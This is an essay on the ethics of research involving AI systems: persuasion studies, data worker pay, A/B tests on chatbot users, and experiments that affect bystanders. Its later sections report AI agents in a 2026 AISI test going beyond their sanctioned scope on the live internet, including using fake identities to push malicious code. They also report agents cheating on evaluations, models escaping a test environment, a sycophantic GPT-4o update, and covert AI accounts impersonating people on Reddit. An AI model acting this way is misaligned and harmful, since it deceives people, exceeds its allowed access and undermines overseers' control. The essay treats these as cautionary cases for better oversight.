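*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the project. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. Participants consented to take part and earned about £12 an hour, and the project had two ethics approvals.

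The AI moved participants' views further than every group of people it was tested against. The table shows how far each group moved those views, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
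| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The donations came out of participants' own payment, so the people persuaded to give more kept slightly less. The amounts were trivial and the cause was good, but with larger sums a debriefing should offer people their money back.

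### Whether the concealment was acceptable

The Common Rule's conditions for waiving or altering consent are similar to the Belmont Report's conditions for withholding information. Sen and colleagues, working from an older text of the rule, say the study must carry no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without changing the consent requirements. Participants should also get the withheld information afterwards whenever appropriate. The current rule keeps these conditions and adds one about identifiable records.

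Fifteen minutes of political argument is no riskier than much of daily life, so the experiments pass the risk test fairly easily. It is less obvious that the researchers needed to conceal the AI. If participants had known that they were talking to an AI, their opinion of AI could have affected how they reacted to the arguments. The researchers also asked how human the partner seemed, which would have been pointless if everybody knew. On the other hand, they cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, which suggests that telling participants might have done the study little harm. But that evidence comes from single written messages and may not hold for live conversation, so the concealment seems justified.

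In most studies of this kind, the team can tell people at the start that their partner may be a person or an AI and that they will find out which at the end, so anyone who objects can decline. Concealment is much harder to defend when people never agreed to be in a study, as on the Reddit forum where researchers secretly posted AI-written comments. A team also should not keep people from refusing by withholding information, such as a plan to train a more persuasive model on their conversations.

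### What a debriefing has to undo

A team can easily tell participants that their partner was an AI, but many took part in several sessions, so the team would have to wait until their last one. Dealing with what the AI told them is harder. An earlier study of 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. It also found that the techniques that made AI more persuasive made it less accurate.

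Participants can't be relied on to notice false claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments, their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Telling participants that their partner was an AI therefore doesn't correct the false claims it made. A good debriefing would correct each one, though participants who were persuaded by accurate arguments don't need a correction. Each conversation contained roughly 37 checkable claims, so no team could do this by hand. But researchers already use language models to find such claims, and could have a model draft the corrections for people to check.

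The main text of the 2026 paper describes no debriefing. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment's effect on donations had also disappeared. These results are reassuring for a single conversation, though some of the AI's effect remained.

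Follow-ups that measure how long persuasion lasts conflict with debriefing, because a debriefing that reversed the persuasion would spoil the measurement. A team could correct the false claims immediately and accept a less clean measurement, or wait until the follow-up to correct them. Leaving people misinformed for ten months to get a better estimate would be hard to justify if the subject were, say, vaccines.

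The records need protecting too. Hackenburg and colleagues released data and code but kept the transcripts private, under an institute policy. Transcripts often contain personal data, and if paired with a record of how much each one changed the participant's views, they could help someone train a more persuasive model. This worry is realistic, because in the 2025 study the team trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations and used it to choose among a chatbot's possible replies. Doing so raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of a far larger commercial model. But keeping the transcripts private makes it harder for outsiders to check the work.

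### What data workers should earn

Most data workers, including labellers and red-teamers, aren't legally human subjects, so their protection depends mainly on contracts, employment law and the developer's own standards.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has published guidance for developers who hire such workers. Paterson and Hawkins describe five steps that Google DeepMind developed with it:

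1. Choose a suitable way of paying, and pay everyone above the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the full project.
3. Find workers who suit the task.
4. Give them instructions that someone has checked.
5. Set up clear and regular ways for them to communicate with the team.

The NeurIPS conference's ethics code calls for a different pay floor, the minimum wage in the data collector's country. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of cyber defence, restates this rule in its checklist. For a US company hiring in Nairobi, the American minimum is probably higher than the local living wage. In San Francisco, the local living wage is higher, since the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour doesn't come close to covering rent. A developer should work out both and pay at least the higher one.

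Either standard does little to protect workers' pay if the developer counts only time on task. A worker's actual hourly wage is the pay for accepted tasks divided by all the hours the job takes.

Suppose a developer pays $0.75 for each pair of chatbot answers a worker compares, and expects each pair to take three minutes. That looks like $15 an hour. In one week, a worker compares 500 pairs in 25 hours. The developer rejects 30 and doesn't pay for them, so she earns 470 × $0.75 = $352.50. She also spends five hours waiting for tasks, two reading instructions and taking an unpaid qualifying test, and one disputing the rejections. She has therefore worked 33 hours for $352.50, or about $10.68 an hour. To pay her $15 an hour for all of her time, the developer would need a rate of $15 × 33 ÷ 470, or about $1.05 a pair, which is about 40% more.

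The pilot should measure these unpaid hours. It should also record how long slower workers take, because a rate based on the median time leaves about half the workers earning less than the target.

In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and reported median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. That comes to about $22,600 a year. The sample was small and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the figures are only a rough guide to the industry.

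### Disturbing material, secrecy and the right to leave

The best-known dispute over disturbing material concerns a January 2023 report in Time magazine that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, a contractor called Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered its infrastructure, benefits and managers. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and had access to counselling.

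American contractors sued Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, in January 2025, alleging that their work had exposed them to disturbing material and harmed them psychologically. The company said that it warns workers about sensitive content in advance, lets them opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes.

Data workers can freely refuse a task only if they have other work to do. A research participant who withdraws keeps the money earned so far and loses little else, but a data worker who refuses a batch of violent text may have no other tasks that day and may fall in the platform's rankings. To make the right to refuse real, a developer should guarantee other tasks at the same rate and make sure that refusals don't count against workers. It can also cap the daily hours spent on violent material and pay for counselling that continues after the contract ends.

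Confidentiality agreements can make these problems worse. McKee warns that they can deter research participants from reporting harm. The same applies to data workers, some of whom may worry that they can't describe the material to a therapist. American labour law protects employees who discuss their pay and conditions with one another, but generally not independent contractors, and many labellers are contractors. The agreement should therefore say, in plain words, that workers may discuss their pay, their conditions and any harm with colleagues, doctors, lawyers, unions and regulators. A developer can still keep an unreleased model secret under those terms.

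AI developers have a large influence on what their suppliers can afford to pay data workers, because they usually choose the material and the deadline and negotiate the price. A developer can write a minimum wage for the workers themselves into the contract, include unpaid time in the hours it covers, and check payslips. Companies often say that the supplier is responsible for pay and conditions. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products had lost their jobs amid a dispute over pay and conditions. GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed them, and Google said that these companies were responsible for their working conditions and that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct.

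## Testing changes on the users of a live product

Unlike people who sign up for a study, chatbot users often don't know they are in one, because developers test new versions on them as part of running the service. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns a small share of accounts to a new version, leaves the others on the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the change.

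Companies call these tests product improvement because they only want to choose a version, and under the Common Rule a test with only that aim isn't research. They also have practical reasons for not asking permission. They run tests constantly, users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and users who are told about a change may react to being told.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

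In the most disputed A/B test so far, Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people during one week in January 2012 (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time someone viewed the feed, though people could still find it on the friend's own page. Each group had a control group that lost a matching share of posts at random. Software counted the emotional words in what people then wrote, so the researchers didn't read any posts.

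In the group that saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the drop in positive words comes to about one word for every five people. They also wrote about 3% fewer words overall, a larger change, but word counts don't directly measure how anyone felt.

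Kramer and colleagues argued that even their smallest effect mattered, because across Facebook it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But any harm would add up in the same way, and a tiny average effect can hide a large effect on a few people who were already depressed.

No ethics board approved the experiment before it ran, because the Common Rule didn't apply to Facebook and because Cornell's board treated the experiment as the company's own. The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. That falls short of the Belmont Report's standard for consent, since users were told nothing about the study's purpose or risks and had no way to leave it. Forbes reported in 2014 that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of uses for personal data four months after the experiment.

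The paper also makes it hard to defend the experiment as just a product test. It describes testing whether emotional posts are more engaging, which a company might well want to know, but also whether emotions spread without face-to-face contact. The second is a general question in psychology, and the aim of answering it is enough to make the experiment research under the Common Rule's definition.

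In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* to the paper. He wrote that the journal's policy is to follow the Common Rule, but that the rule did not apply to Facebook when it collected the data and did not stop the researchers from using it. The journal did not retract the paper. Facebook announced its internal review process later that year. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues warned in Nature that the outcry would lead companies to run such trials in secret. This is a reasonable worry, since a company could avoid criticism by not publishing its experiments.

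### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company had carried out. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, tested for safety, and had in-house experts spend time with the model. It also ran an A/B test on a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

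The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. It gave the favourable test results more weight than the experts' impressions and released the new version.

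OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions overnight on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

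OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching this failure, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to win it in the test too.

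OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It said it would also test for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The first promise matters most because it allows a tester's doubts to outweigh good A/B results. However, OpenAI wants to release the model, and it still decides whether those doubts are serious enough to block it. Volunteers may not help much, since people who sign up to try new models are probably more enthusiastic about them than most users.

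### A trial that asked for consent

A few weeks before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published a trial on the emotional effects of using ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report recruiting 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. WCG, a commercial review board, approved the trial, and participants explicitly agreed to have their individual data analyzed. Participants used accounts created for the study for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They received $100 for completing the study, which gave them a reason to stay even if they felt worse.

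In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants decided how long to use it, so longer use may have been a symptom of loneliness and not a cause. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the decline.

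The trial also shows why usage is a poor measure of success. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for those with text, so an A/B test that counted only minutes would favour the engaging voice without measuring loneliness or dependence. At equal usage, the engaging voice was associated with less of both than text, but longer use was associated with worse outcomes and the voice's advantage faded.

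Phang and colleagues write that users should be told about any experiment relating to emotional well-being and should opt in to it. OpenAI didn't design the April update as such an experiment, so it may not have thought to apply this principle to its A/B test. Yet the update changed how the model responded to people's doubts and anger. It would be better to decide whether to ask for consent based on how a change might affect users, whatever the purpose of the test.

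### The conditions for waiving consent

If a university had helped run the April test under the Common Rule and had asked its review board to waive consent, the test would have had to meet the five conditions in 45 CFR 46.116(f), most of which appear in Emory University's *Waiver of Consent*. The same five conditions apply to a study that conceals something from recruited participants.

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk. UNMC's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization*, a policy from a medical centre in Nebraska, compares the risk with the daily life of an average person, not that of the particular subject. A few days of flattery probably passes on this reading. It might fail if the board considered a user in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI itself later said that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.
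2. The researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. CHOP, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, stresses that difficulty in getting consent isn't enough. UNMC accepts that a very large sample can be a reason, but that suits old medical records better than a chatbot, whose developer can put a message on every user's screen. OpenAI surveyed more than 4,000 users through a pop-up. It could ask in the same way and randomise among those who agree, so the April test would probably fail here.
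3. If the study uses identifiable private information, it couldn't practicably do without the identities. Comparing the ratings of two versions requires only totals. Finding out whether particular users get worse over several weeks requires linking their records, so a team should keep identities only for that purpose.
4. The waiver doesn't harm people's rights and welfare. A new layout would easily pass. A model that agrees with someone who wants to stop taking necessary medication would not.
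5. People learn about the study afterwards, whenever appropriate. This is the easiest condition to meet, because the developer can send everyone in the test a short message. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

A developer outside the rule can still use these conditions to sort its tests. It can reasonably test speed, layout and formatting without asking users. For changes to how a model handles emotions, advice or disagreement, it can invite users to join a standing pool of testers, explain in general terms what they might see, and let them leave through a setting. Telling testers that the model's manner may vary reveals much less than telling them to watch for flattery, so it should distort their reactions less.

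### How many people to expose

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and the developer tests a change on 1% of them, or 12 million people. If the change harms 1 in 10,000, the test harms 1,200 people. The Common Rule defines minimal risk by the danger to each participant, so a review board could call this risk minimal without considering the total number harmed. But boards must also check that a study minimises its risks, and the simplest way to do that is to expose fewer people.

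The smallest useful test depends on how common the harm already is and how large a rise the developer wants to detect. If p₁ is the rate under the old version and p₂ the rate under the new one, the number needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, this gives about 235,000 people per group. The new version would harm about 24 more people in its group than the old one would. Testing it on 12 million people would harm 1,200 more, and releasing it to everyone would harm 120,000 more. A developer can also start with roughly 11,000 people per group, which is enough to detect a tenfold rise and could catch the worst changes before many people use them.

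These figures assume that the developer can count the harm perfectly. Suppose instead that it uses software to look for signs of crisis in conversations, and the software catches every real case but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users. The false alarms make the difference between the groups harder to detect, so the test now needs about 1.8 million people per group. Reading conversations for this purpose also raises privacy problems. Some harms, such as a quarrel with a spouse over bad advice, may never appear in the chat.

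Trials that people agree to join are usually too small to replace tests on live users for detecting rare harms, but they are better at finding which measures reflect people's well-being. A developer can then use those measures in a larger test.

### Objections to testing, and to releasing without a test

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, accepts that developers need to study language models in ordinary use, because laboratory tests can't reproduce all the conditions of that use. He groups the ethical problems under four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and distributing benefits and risks fairly.

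Mollen argues that researchers may not be able to tell whom a test has affected, which makes it hard to compensate them for any harm. He adds that developers can't fix a language model after a bad outcome as simply as they could redesign a toaster, and may only be able to recall it. The April update partly supports this. OpenAI restored the old model in about a day, but that didn't help anyone who had already acted on the new model's advice.

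The principle of doing good requires research to have social value, and Mollen worries that private companies will study what is profitable in the short term. Testing on users can also undermine their autonomy, because they can't refuse to take part in a study they don't know about, and they may be unable to avoid a system used at work or in a government office. It can be unfair to vulnerable people, because researchers can't give them extra protection without knowing who they are. Companies may also prefer to test where oversight is weakest and keep what they learn to themselves.

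In his dissertation, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that people who test technology in the real world can't uphold many existing norms, including informed consent and the right to withdraw, without severely changing how they test. This is convincing for a camera system on a busy street, but it seems too pessimistic for a chatbot with user accounts, because the developer knows which accounts are in the test and can ask their owners for consent, exclude them or switch them back to the previous version.

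The main argument for A/B testing is that the alternative is often worse, because a company that doesn't test a change on 1% of its users may simply release it to all of them. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to the experiment but not to the company imposing either version on everyone without knowing its effects. She and her colleagues studied such reactions in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often thought it acceptable to give everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but inappropriate to assign the two at random to find out which worked better.

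Some researchers don't interpret such reactions as a dislike of experiments. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found in *Critical Condition* that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst version. This suggests that people object mostly to how the company treats the group given that version.

Meyer's argument is strong when a company would release the change anyway and the test can detect the harm that matters. The April test met the first condition but not the second. Exposing a small number of people was better than exposing everyone, but the test gave OpenAI false confidence just before a full release. The argument is weaker for the Facebook study, because nobody was proposing to hide cheerful posts from all users. Meyer could reply that Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed with unknown effects on their moods, but that is a better reason to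 study the existing filter than to make some people's feeds gloomier.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for testing in real-world conditions, and unlike the Common Rule, they bind companies that pay for their own tests. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. Developers must register the test and have the national market surveillance authority approve their test plan, though no reply within 30 days generally counts as approval. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Developers must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and they must protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.

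Article 61 covers consent. Before the test, participants must be told its aims, its length, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and demand deletion of their personal data. The law makes an exception for police systems where asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on participants.

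These articles wouldn't have applied to the April update. They cover systems for sensitive uses listed in the act, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or assessing creditworthiness, and a general chatbot isn't covered just because people might use it for these things. They also deal with tests done before a system goes on the market, while an A/B test usually changes a product already on the market. So these articles may require a developer to get written consent from 200 applicants before testing a hiring tool on them, but don't require it to get consent from 12 million people before changing their chatbot's personality.

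*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. Articles 60 and 61 are in a separate chapter that was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, so they appear to apply already. They may have little practical effect until the postponed duties apply, because a developer that doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements can often put its system straight on the market.

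Mollen argues that companies can't ignore mandatory rules of this kind and that the rules let governments assess a test before it starts, but he warns that they can also encourage box-ticking. Even so, a chatbot developer could voluntarily use the ready-made consent form in Article 61 for its riskier tests.

### Tests that involve minors

Teenagers need separate treatment because they can't legally consent to most studies. Under the Common Rule's extra protections for children, researchers normally need a parent's permission and the child's assent, meaning active agreement. A review board can waive the parent's permission in some cases, such as studies of abuse or neglect. This matters for chatbots because a teenager may be asking about something that happened at home.

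Product tests can easily include minors by accident. The only entry condition Kramer and colleagues state is viewing Facebook in English. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13, so their sample probably included minors. Suppose 5% of the 12 million people in the earlier example are under 18, and age-estimation software misses one in ten of them. A test meant only for adults would then include 60,000 minors. A developer should therefore measure how often its age estimates are wrong before relying on them to exclude anyone.

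Some companies have changed their products for teenagers. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a commentary on industry research, reports that Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has quiet hours and notifies parents of high-risk conversations. OpenAI places users in this version if its software estimates that they are under 18, whether or not they asked for it. Character.AI's change removes the risk of open-ended chat along with any benefit, while OpenAI's keeps both, so OpenAI needs evidence about how the restrictions work.

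Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for independent studies of 13- to 17-year-olds. Applicants must explain who will review the ethics of their study, how they will obtain consent and assent, and what they will do if a teenager reveals harm or imminent danger. These requirements are sensible, and they are stricter than anything the Common Rule requires of OpenAI's own tests on the teenagers who use ChatGPT.

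The grants leave OpenAI with considerable influence over the research. A panel of its own experts and advisers chooses the projects, and the company may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. It encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require them to. SmarterArticles objects that the terms don't guarantee a right to publish or require researchers to register their plans in advance. Registration would make it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Both objections seem right, and OpenAI could meet them by adding two clauses to the grant agreement.

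SmarterArticles also complains, less persuasively, that researchers who hear back in November 2026 must submit an update by the end of March 2027 and may spend half of that time waiting for ethics approval. OpenAI asks only for a progress report at that point, with early findings where appropriate, so a longer study is still possible.

Keeping teenagers out of A/B tests protects them only until the release. If the developer gives them a model tested only on adults, they all receive an untested change at once, which is the outcome that Meyer's argument warns about. The developer should run a small study with parental permission and the teenagers' own assent, and hold back the teen version until it has seen the results.

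## Protecting people who never joined the study

A developer that tests a change on its own users can at least write to them afterwards. But some studies also affect people who have no connection with the researchers, such as volunteers who maintain software or readers of an online forum. Nobody recruits these bystanders or tells them about the study, so they can't refuse to take part.

### Flawed patches for Linux

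In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the free software at the core of most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose a change to Linux, called a patch, and maintainers decide whether to accept it. The researchers used invented names to send maintainers a few small patches, each of which fixed a minor problem but introduced a worse one. By their account, they pointed out the flaw whenever a maintainer seemed ready to accept a patch, so no flawed code from the experiment got into Linux.

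The researchers asked the university's review board about the study only after people had criticised it online, and the board decided that it wasn't research on people. They explained that they were studying the process of reviewing patches, not individual behaviour, and that they collected no personal information.

In April 2021, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned the university from contributing after another member of the group sent suspicious-looking patches. Linux developers then rechecked 435 of the university's earlier patches and found most of them sound. If each took half an hour, the recheck took more than 200 hours, far longer than reviewing the experimental patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

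The board's decision is hard to defend, even under the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. The researchers corresponded with the maintainers to test whether they would notice a flaw, and how well people do their job is information about them.

### Covert AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The forum prohibits bots and requires people to disclose AI-written comments.

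According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model compared them, and the winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies were based only on the post. For others, a separate model first read the poster's history and estimated the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. A third group came from a model the researchers had trained on forum comments that had previously changed people's minds.

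According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the AI also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26.

The researchers said a university ethics committee had approved their work. But a university spokesperson told Engadget that the committee's recommendations weren't legally binding, and that it had advised the researchers that "the rules of the platform should be fully complied with". The researchers couldn't have followed that advice and run the experiment as designed, because the forum's rules prohibited what they planned to do. A committee that could refuse a study, as an American review board can, would have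 had to deal with this conflict before the experiment began.

The researchers argued that the study was low-risk and that its benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They said that anyone can already use language models to persuade people, and that malicious actors could do so on a large scale, for example to manipulate elections. This is a good reason to study persuasion, but it doesn't show that the study had to be secret. Other teams have tested AI persuasion on thousands of people who agreed to take part, and the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on its members. Secrecy did add some realism, because people may argue differently on a forum they use every day. But that seems too small a gain to justify deceiving people who had come to discuss their views with other people.

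Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university gave the study's leader a formal warning. Its ethics committee planned stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

Reddit also let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. About 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or a background, and 46% referred to the identity of the person they addressed or of a group. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. These figures are approximate because another language model labelled the comments, though the team checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors.

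Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines should prohibit impersonation and have researchers consult the community as well as individuals. This seems right, because the experiment also harmed members who never received an AI reply, by giving them less reason to believe that a stranger who describes an assault is a real person.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks) could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

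In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The Minnesota researchers had deceived maintainers on purpose, but nobody had told this agent to deceive anyone.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This isn't a reliable rate for the model, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI also disclosed that a mistake in some of the prompts had led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The mistake doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

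AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools; they didn't break out of its test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, as it admits, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

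AISI had some warning. On July 21, four days before the first of these actions, AISI (2026) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but this cheating showed that agents would look for ways to complete tasks that their testers hadn't intended.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, about the incident and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an independent review by METR.

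AISI reports no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. This counts harm narrowly, because the maintainer still had to deal with a fraudulent patch and invented people, which is much of what Linux maintainers objected to in the Minnesota study.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It promised to use monitoring that can block an action during a run, to check that tasks can be solved as intended, and to design tests on the assumption that a capable model may overstep. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) that it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its testing.

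AISI's incident was one of several like it in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models reached real systems because an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected its tests to the internet.

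### Why the usual definition leaves bystanders out

The Common Rule's definition of a human subject covers only people *about* whom a researcher obtains information, and AISI wanted information about models. A review board applying this definition would have found no human subjects in AISI's plan. The maintainer wouldn't have become one later either, because AISI was still studying the agent.

The people who posted on r/changemyview were clearly subjects, since the researchers measured whether they changed their minds. But the researchers didn't measure the many others who could read the AI comments in the same threads. The Common Rule requires boards to minimise risks to subjects, so even a binding review of the Zurich study might have overlooked these readers.

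Computer security researchers had already run into this problem. Someone who studies a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have hijacked, is interested in the criminals' software. The owners of the computers aren't subjects of the study, but a careless experiment could damage their machines or expose their data.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the Belmont principles to information and communication technology research. It proposed asking whether an activity has "human-harming potential", rather than just whether it involves human subjects. Respect for persons then extends to people whom the research affects but does not target. Researchers should list everyone with a stake in the work, including users, network owners and the criminals who might exploit its results, and weigh the risks and benefits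 for all of them. The report also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to check which laws apply, be open about their methods and be accountable for their actions.

They also set out what researchers should do if something goes wrong. A team should prepare for the worst plausible outcomes and draw up a list of people to notify. If it can't reach everyone affected, it should tell a service provider that can limit the harm, though some providers won't be able or willing to act.

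*The Menlo Report* is less convincing on consent. It suggests that a platform's owner may be able to consent on behalf of its users when it isn't practical for researchers to ask them. Requiring the owner's consent would probably have stopped the Zurich experiment, since Reddit was unlikely to agree to it. But an AI developer that experiments on its own platform would be giving itself permission.

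Its advice that boards compare a study's risks with what people already experience online, such as crashes and malicious software, also has a weakness. The comparison makes sense for accidents, but a researcher could use it to excuse deliberate deception, since fraud is common online. The Zurich team came close to this in its defence, but people can reasonably expect a university to treat them better than a criminal would.

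The framework is also not binding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, objected that the principles were unenforceable and gave individuals few rights. It urged the department to follow existing privacy laws instead (EPIC, 2012).

### A checklist to use before a test

A developer can turn the Menlo approach into four questions and answer them in writing before each test.

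1. Who could this test reach? The team should list everyone an agent could contact or affect if it used all the access it has, including people it could reach through a website or another company's software.
2. Does the test need live access to people or systems? If it does, the team should allow only the connections it needs and ask permission from whoever runs the systems at the other end.
3. Who is watching, and can they stop the test? At least one person should have the authority to stop it without asking the project's manager. The test should also stop automatically if the monitoring fails.
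4. Whom will the team notify if something goes wrong, and how will it repair the harm? The team needs contact details, a deadline for telling people, and money and staff to clean up.

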